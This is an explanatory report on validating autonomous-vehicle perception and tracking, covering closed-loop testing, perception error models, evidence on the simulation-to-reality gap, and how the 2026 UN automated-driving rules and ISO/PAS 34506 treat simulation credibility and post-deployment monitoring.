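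The tracker could score perfectly on MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA throughout, because those metrics cover boxes and identities but not speed. The consequences also depend on the situation. A delay of up to 0.3 seconds would have been harmless here, and from 40 metres away the car would have stopped in time even with the full delay. A planner that slowed down for anyone near the kerb might also have avoided the collision. For this reason, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) argue in *PEM* that no perception score can apply equally well to every planner.

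An earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), gives the example of an experimental self-driving car that killed a pedestrian crossing the road in poor light in March 2018. Investigators found that the car's decision-making could not cope with realistic perception errors.

### Recorded and closed-loop tests

If the driver in a recorded test braked for the woman, the video shows the car slowing down no matter how late the tracker estimates her speed. In a closed-loop test, the planner acts on the tracks, the simulator moves the car, and the next image shows the view from the car's new position.

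Feedback can turn a brief error into a permanent one. Suppose a drone is filming a runner and its tracker assigns her identity to a man who crosses her path. In a test on recorded video, she stays in the picture and the tracker may correct itself two seconds later. In a closed-loop test, the drone turns to follow the man, the runner leaves the picture, and the tracker cannot recover. Feedback can also help, since a car that slows down after losing a pedestrian has more time to find her again.

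A closed-loop test also needs traffic that reacts. When the other vehicles only repeat their recorded paths, a car behind may hit the test vehicle if the test vehicle brakes earlier than the original driver did. The simulator would then report a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

An older study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), measured how often recorded and closed-loop tests disagree. It tested three publicly available networks that steer a car directly from camera images, using 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. A network passed the recorded test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. These limits are roughly equivalent, because a steering error of 2.5 degrees moves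 a car about a metre sideways over 22.5 metres, the distance it covers in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

| Network | Passed only the recorded test | Passed only the closed-loop test | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 | 1 | 49 |
| Chauffeur | 57 | 0 | 33 |
| Komanda | 53 | 1 | 36 |

The verdicts differed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios, nearly always because the recorded test was too lenient. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, but the errors accumulated and the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

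Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the cheaper recorded test would be enough. Their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the two tests would disagree about a modern tracker. Each of the three networks failed at least 72 of the 90 closed-loop scenarios. The recorded test also used an average error, while the closed-loop test used the largest departure from the lane's centre, so some disagreement would have arisen even without feedback. Because both tests ran in a simulator, the study doesn't show which test's result would have been right on a real road.

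### Perception error models

A closed-loop test normally renders every camera image and lidar scan and runs the perception software on them, which takes a lot of computation. A perception error model replaces both steps. It takes the true positions of objects from the simulator, adds errors like those of the real perception system, and passes the result to the planner.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted such models to the nuScenes driving recordings, using the perception software from Apollo, an open-source driving system:

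1. They ran the software on 1,000 labelled scenes, each 20 seconds long.
2. They matched each object it reported to a true object no more than 10 metres away.
3. They grouped the results by the object's position and visibility, using rings 10 metres deep, sectors of 30 degrees and four levels of visibility.
4. For each group, they estimated how often the software lost an object it had just detected, and how often it found one it had just missed.
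5. They measured the average and spread of the errors in distance and direction for the detected objects.

Groups with few examples borrow information from neighbouring positions.

The fourth step matters because a detection rate alone doesn't show how long losses last. Suppose the software detects an object in 90% of frames. If each frame were independent, only one loss in 10,000 would last at least five frames. If a lost object instead has an 80% chance of staying lost in the next frame, 41% of losses last that long, and the detection rate can still be 90%.

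Piazzoni and colleagues used the models to compare a front camera, a lidar, and a combination of camera, lidar and radar. They connected each model to Apollo's planner in a driving simulator and ran each of three scenarios 500 times. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped into the road. The car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera's errors, and in none with the errors of the lidar or the combination.

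The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but its position errors were so large that the planner didn't detect the impending collision. When the car was also following another vehicle, it drove more slowly and, with the same camera model, came within a metre of an obstacle in only 59.0% of runs.

*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that error models trained to imitate lidar detectors in CARLA reduced the computation needed for a driving task while keeping the measures of driving and perception accurate. The models learned from simulated data, so the result shows that they can replace a rendered test, but it does not show that either kind of test matches driving on a real road.

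#### What the models leave out

An error model contains only the kinds of error its designers include, which Piazzoni and colleagues describe as its main limitation. Their model has no false alarms, so it can't show a car braking for an object that isn't there. It also leaves out the effects of weather and of an object's type and size.

The model also treats each object's errors as independent. On a real street, low sun might hide three pedestrians at once, but the model would count this as three unrelated misses. It also doesn't account for how long an object has been lost, so a simulated car that disappeared three seconds ago is as likely to return as one that has just disappeared. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, so the model can't learn how often shorter losses occur.

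This model wouldn't reproduce the speed error in the braking example either. It draws a new position error each time it reports an object, while the tracker's speed estimate stays too low for several frames in a row. A developer could add a speed error that starts when a pedestrian reappears and shrinks by 15% per frame, but would first have to know that the tracker makes this error.

An error model is valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. For a model fitted to real data, checking this fully requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier but, as Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge, arguably less effective.

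### Whether failures carry over to a physical vehicle

The most direct check is to run the same scenario in simulation and with a real vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small model car on indoor tracks. They compared four kinds of test:

- **Simulation:** the car, track and sensor data were all virtual.
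- **Vehicle in the loop:** the real car drove, but its software received simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car drove with its own sensors, and the researchers added virtual objects to the sensor data.
- **Real test:** the car, sensors and obstacles were all real.

The researchers tested two driving systems. The modular system found obstacles with lidar and planned a path round them. The end-to-end system was a single network that steered from camera images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table gives the number of failures.

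| System and scenario | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
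| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

On the bend, the simulator made the modular system look more reliable than it was and the end-to-end system look less reliable. In the new room, it made the end-to-end system look more reliable than it was. That system's network had learned from real images of the first room, and the researchers think the simulation missed the effect of moving to a new one because its visuals stayed the same.

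To find the cause of the modular system's failures, they repeated the test on the bend but gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. So perception errors had caused the real failures, and a test that gave the planner perfect positions would not have revealed these failures.

Counting failures can also miss differences in where they happen. With the vehicle in the loop, the modular system hit a different obstacle than in the real test and left its lane in a different place. In mixed reality, it hit the same obstacle as in the real test. A tracker developer could use mixed reality to make a virtual pedestrian step out in front of a real car on an empty test track, although the pedestrian's appearance would still be rendered.

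Closed-loop tests also depend on how accurately the simulated car moves. On left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, but the simulated car's was 0.98. The same steering command would therefore lead to different camera views, even with perfect rendering.

The failure counts are small. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in the real and simulated runs on the bend, all four failures would still occur in just one of the two settings about 8% of the time. Under the same assumption, the chance of a five-to-none split for the end-to-end system is below 1%. The obstacles didn't move, so the experiment didn't test tracking over time.

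A result from a model car does not automatically apply to a full-size one, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 mapping study of research on the simulation-to-reality gap. They cite work by Fremont and colleagues, who specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle.

### Different simulators and repeated runs

A developer can run the same test in several simulators, and the mapping study describes two ways to use the results. Digital siblings combines the simulators' predictions, while MultiSim searches for failures across simulators. The benefits reported for these methods do not establish that results on which simulators agree also hold in the real world.

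If three simulators each missed 30% of real failures, and their misses were independent, all three would miss only 2.7% of those failures. But if none of them simulates raindrops on the lens, all three may miss every failure that raindrops cause. The developer can still use disagreements between simulators to choose scenes for physical tests, but should include some scenes on which the simulators agree, to look for shared errors.

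The same simulator can also produce different test results when it repeats a scene, a problem called non-determinism or flakiness. Timing is one possible cause. If the computer is busy, the tracker may process a frame late or skip it, so the car brakes at a slightly different moment. Making the simulator wait for the tracker removes this variation, but it also hides delays that the real system may have. Song and colleagues report a practitioner's view that finding such delays requires tests with real hardware.

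If a scene fails in 30% of runs, two runs have different results 42% of the time. A developer would need nine runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that a scene is safe, and a change in the result after a software update may not be caused by the update.

Results also vary between real tests. The modular system failed four of its eight real runs on the bend, so if two of those runs were chosen at random, one would pass and the other fail 57% of the time. Even a perfect simulator would often disagree with a single real run of this scene. The developer should repeat both the simulated and real tests and compare the failure rates.

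### What the 2026 mapping study found

Lambertenghi and colleagues examined the evidence researchers offer when they claim that a simulated driving test corresponds to reality. In May 2026, they searched a database of scientific literature for work published since 2018, found 4,195 publications and selected 235 studies.

Of these 235 studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap, and 76 of those also measured it. The other 56 studies only measured it. Of the 103 that only tried to reduce the gap, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether they had succeeded.

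The researchers sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 61 studies that reported measurements from more than one family, only three covered all four. Safety outcomes appeared in 34 studies. Few studies examined tracking. Two covered lidar detection and tracking, one covered camera detection and tracking, and two covered perception and tracking with several sensors.

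A flaw in the simulated images affects a test's verdict only if it changes how the car drives, and only if that change is large enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that each step needs its own evidence. Better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can determine whether it stops in time. They therefore warn that reducing a discrepancy between simulation and reality doesn't by itself show that simulated and real-world tests will give the same verdict.

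The study covers only peer-reviewed work in English on automated driving, so it may miss industrial tests and offers little evidence about drones or other robots. Its counts show what researchers chose to measure, not how well their methods work.

The researchers call for paired simulated and physical tests that report every combination of pass and fail. An invented example with 100 scenes shows why a single agreement rate isn't enough:

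| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 88 | 4 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 5 | 3 |

The verdicts agree in 91% of the scenes, but the simulator finds only three of the seven real failures. A simulator that passed every scene would agree with reality in 93% and find none of the failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues also recommend separating routine scenes from those close to the limit between pass and fail. In the braking example, an extra tenth of a second can decide whether the car stops in time, so a simulator that agrees with reality on hundreds of easy scenes may still be wrong about the braking scene.

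## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

In the European Union and Japan, a manufacturer must convince an approval authority that its simulation results can be trusted before a self-driving car goes on sale. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a regulator may not examine the evidence until something goes wrong. The UN's first global rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, allow simulated tests as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible, meaning good enough for a stated use.

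### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the same technical requirements in two legal forms. The law firm Bennett Jones explains on Mondaq that UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also covers the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

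UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global regulation, lists four things that a manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer supports this claim about the whole car with narrower claims, such as "the car detects pedestrians in fog early enough to stop". A tracker's simulated results can be evidence for a narrower claim like that, but the authority doesn't approve the tracker by itself.

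The car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and no MOTA or HOTA score corresponds to that standard. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

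A late amendment listed by UNECE requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning the renderer, sensor models and other software that together produce a simulated test. According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also required manufacturers to document their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical error estimates, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum fidelity but required quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so benefits if manufacturers see simulation as a legal necessity.

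Bennett Jones reports that the framework assumes the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. A tracker that retrains its own network on the road, as DARTH does, would conflict with that assumption. The case is less clear for a tracker with fixed weights and a growing memory of past objects, because the memory can also change which tracks the car acts on.

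Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Under guidance proposed to UNECE, they may do this virtually, within the toolchain's scope and capability, and may choose scenes inside, at the edge of, or outside the operating conditions. An assessor who uses the manufacturer's simulator will reproduce any error in how it models fog, so a physical test is much stronger confirmation of perception claims.

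The guidance is still a draft, which the forum could adopt in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). UNECE describes the guidance as covering simulation credibility, confirmatory tests and reporting templates without adding obligations.

### When the rules take effect

Sources differ on when the rules will take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected them to enter into force in roughly one month. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quoted an official who expected January 2027. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, expected implementation in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Shaping the standard*, 2026).

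The formal notice of Regulation No. 185 that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July 2026 supports the January date. Countries have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than a fifth of the 1958 agreement's 62 parties object, which means at least 13, the regulation enters into force on the day of its adoption, which should be about 30 January 2027.

The global regulation has no single date of that kind because it becomes enforceable only through national law. UNECE records that it entered the Global Registry on 24 June 2026. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country should start the process of adopting some or all of the regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't.

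### The earlier EU regulation and the new ISO document

The EU had already accepted simulated evidence on similar terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. According to its preamble, automated driving is too complex for performance tests alone, so manufacturers must also provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation also sets criteria for judging the manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". UNECE's rules on driver assistance also have an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

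The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system, and gives missed detections, fog, rain and shadows as examples. A tracker that loses a pedestrian in fog is therefore a safety problem under the regulation even if every component works as designed.

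On 5 November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that ISO had published an international method for checking a simulator, which neither the EU nor the UN rules provided. The document, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, sets out how to qualify a simulator for testing automated vehicles. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

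The document provides for qualifying a simulation environment at three levels: its performance, its development and its use. A manufacturer can use the result to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but must still meet the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the document, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods. His comment suggests the first edition may have gaps for newer techniques such as generated video. The document's designers also meant its principles to apply to autonomous ships and aircraft.

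### A credibility assessment for rendered fog

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use rendered fog to support the claim that, in daylight fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres, the tracker reports any pedestrian within 40 metres of the car in half a second. A credibility assessment would usually cover seven items.

The first is the **intended use**. The claim states the conditions, the distance and the time limit, so the assessor knows what the simulator has to get right. It covers only the tracker, and that limit matters. Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues pointed out that a simulator can suit planning tests but not perception tests, where light, shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. A fog simulator could be good enough to test whether the planner slows down when it receives fewer tracks, but of little use for predicting which tracks real fog would remove. A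 general certificate for the simulator would not distinguish between these two uses.

The claim should also define what the tracker has to follow. During the UN negotiations, an expert proposed counting animals as road users, and others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to explore the proposal further.

The **assumptions and limits** come next. A simple fog model assumes that density is the same everywhere and leaves out the glow around headlights and the drops on the lens. The manufacturer can easily list these omissions, but working out how much they matter is harder. With 100 metres of visibility, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 30% of her contrast in uniform fog. If a thicker bank doubles the average density between her and the car, she keeps only 9%. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) proposes a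 separate document to show that a sensor model is credible within its simulator, and expects similar documents for the rest of the toolchain.

**Verification of the code** checks whether the software calculates what its designers intended. In the fog model described earlier, an object 50 metres away should keep 22% of its contrast when visibility is 100 metres. The team can test this without real fog by rendering a black-and-white target at that distance and measuring its contrast. It should repeat the test near the edge of the image, because engines often store how far an object is in front of the camera instead of its distance along the line of sight. An object 50 metres ahead and 45 degrees to the side is 71 metres from the camera and should keep 12% of its contrast, but code that uses the forward distance gives it 22%.

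London reports that rFpro has validated its simulated fog against theoretical data. Agreement with theory is good evidence that the code follows the physics its designers chose, but it doesn't show that a particular camera and tracker respond to it as they would to real fog.

**Validation against physical tests** is the hardest item to complete. The manufacturer needs matched pairs made from labelled recordings of pedestrians in real fog. Suppose it collects six recordings, and the gap in the share of pedestrians reported in time has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across them. The 95% interval then extends 6.3 points either side of the average. Even if the measured gap averaged zero, the manufacturer couldn't show that the true gap was below 5 points.

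A fog chamber would provide more recordings, but the artificial rain experiments described earlier suggest that the team would have to check the droplets as well as the visibility.

The team can measure only part of the uncertainty in a simulation result. If the visibility reading of 100 metres could be off by 20% either way, the pedestrian at 40 metres keeps between 22% and 37% of her contrast. The team can render the scene at 80, 100 and 120 metres and report how much the tracker's result changes. It can't do the same for drops on the lens if the simulator can't draw them. The assessor should therefore read the reported margin as covering only the effects the team modelled.

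**Version control** means recording the exact renderer, 3D models, fog settings, scenes and tracker behind each result, so that someone else can repeat the test. Teams can easily overlook the version of the tracker that runs in the vehicle. A practitioner told Song and colleagues that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. For example, suppose the tracker discards detections with confidence scores below 0.5. If a faint pedestrian scores 0.502 on the development computer and 0.498 in the vehicle, the tracker will discard the pedestrian only in the vehicle. The team should run the converted version in the simulator, because that is the system the authority will approve.

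The last item is **staff competence**. A manufacturer can submit training records for the people who built the fog and ran the tests. It is harder to tell whether anyone involved understands both how fog scatters light and how trackers fail, and the assessor needs much the same knowledge. According to a summary by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the qualifications of authorities and technical services were still an open issue at a workshop on replacing some physical vehicle tests with virtual ones.

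If the manufacturer can't complete the validation, it can narrow the claim. The EU regulation recognises strategies such as reducing the maximum speed in bad weather. Suppose the real recordings support the claim only up to 25 metres. With the 0.9-second delay and braking from the earlier late-speed-estimate example, a car can stop within that distance from about 50 km/h. The manufacturer could limit the car to a lower speed than that in fog, or not allow it to drive in fog.

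### Judgement or a fixed limit

The UN rules, with good reason, don't set a largest acceptable gap between simulated and real results. The harm from a tracking delay depends on the planner, as the braking example showed. A fixed limit on an image distance or a tracking score would also give manufacturers a target to tune towards, and could become obsolete when rendering methods change. London adds that a simulator's accuracy depends on how people configure it, which makes toolchains hard to compare, and suspects this is why the rules avoid a threshold.

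Interviews by Song and colleagues suggest that the industry has no agreed number either. Practitioners decide when to stop testing by combining requirements, scenario coverage, mileage and engineering experience, and some said that time and resources also influence how much they test. One uses goal structuring notation, which diagrams how evidence supports each claim, but still finds it difficult to say what "safe enough" means in the top-level claim. None reported an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is complete or realistic enough. The researchers relied on the practitioners' own accounts and didn't inspect any company's test files.

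The objection is that, without a limit, the permitted gap depends on which authority examines the file. Suppose two manufacturers' simulators both overstate the share of pedestrians reported in time by 8 percentage points, and the manufacturers give identical explanations to different authorities. One authority accepts the explanation and the other refuses it. Under the 1958 agreement, the approved car can be sold in both countries, so the stricter authority's judgement gives its own public little protection. Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval, and the British representative said they applied only to the authority that grants it.

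The rules also leave some gaps in assessment. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. The workshop on virtual testing also left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved.

On balance, the case against one universal number is convincing, but an authority could still require each manufacturer to set its own limits. Before testing, the manufacturer would state the largest acceptable gap for every claim and justify that limit by the gap's effect on the car's behaviour. It would then report the measured gap with an interval, and the statistical certificates described earlier could supply some of those intervals. Assessors would still have to judge whether 5 points is a sensible limit for pedestrians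 in fog, but they could compare limits across manufacturers, which is hard to do with written explanations alone.

### Monitoring after deployment

The rules allow argument and judgement as evidence before a car goes on sale, so they depend heavily on what manufacturers learn afterwards. Bennett Jones reports that manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical events, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating conditions.

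These data can test the simulated result if the manufacturer turns it into a prediction. Suppose the simulations imply that the tracker will report one pedestrian in 1,000 too late in fog. The manufacturer should then expect about five late reports in 5,000 encounters. If it finds 15, the simulations almost certainly underestimated the rate of late reports in the fog the cars met, because the predicted rate would produce 15 or more only about 0.02% of the time.

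Late reports are hard to find because most tracking errors cause no collision or emergency manoeuvre, and a car can't log a pedestrian it never detected. The European Commission has studied warning signs that appear before crashes, using SHRP2, a collection of recordings of ordinary human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In separating crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Neither measure helps if an automated car calculates it from its own tracks and the tracker has lost the vehicle ahead.

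A manufacturer therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the live tracker. It can compare camera tracks with lidar tracks, or have people label a random sample of foggy recordings. It can also run a slower tracker backwards through the video. If the live tracker first logs a pedestrian 15 metres ahead on an open road, tracing her back through earlier frames may show when it should have found her.

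The late amendment that UNECE lists also requires recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle travels 105 metres in the seven seconds before the event, which should often be enough to reconstruct what the tracker missed. The manufacturer can then build a synthetic copy of the scene and see whether the tracker fails there too. If it doesn't, the engineers have found a specific fault in the simulator or the copy. But copies of real failures alone can't show how often the simulator produces false alarms, so the engineers should also copy some uneventful drives.

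How much data vehicles should have to store is disputed. CLEPA warns that requiring too much would raise costs and complicate vehicle design. But if manufacturers keep only data from the seconds around serious events, they lose the records of ordinary encounters they need to calculate an error rate.

Monitoring is also slow in rare conditions. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 10 hours a day, with fog 1% of the time, collects 10 hours of foggy driving a day. To show with 95% confidence that a particular serious error happens less than once in 1,000 hours of fog, the fleet would need about 3,000 foggy hours without that error, which would take 300 days. Other road users are exposed to the risk during that time. One practitioner told Song and colleagues that their employer releases its system in stages with mileage targets, which limits how many people are put at risk if the simulation results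 were too optimistic and real driving has not yet revealed the problem.
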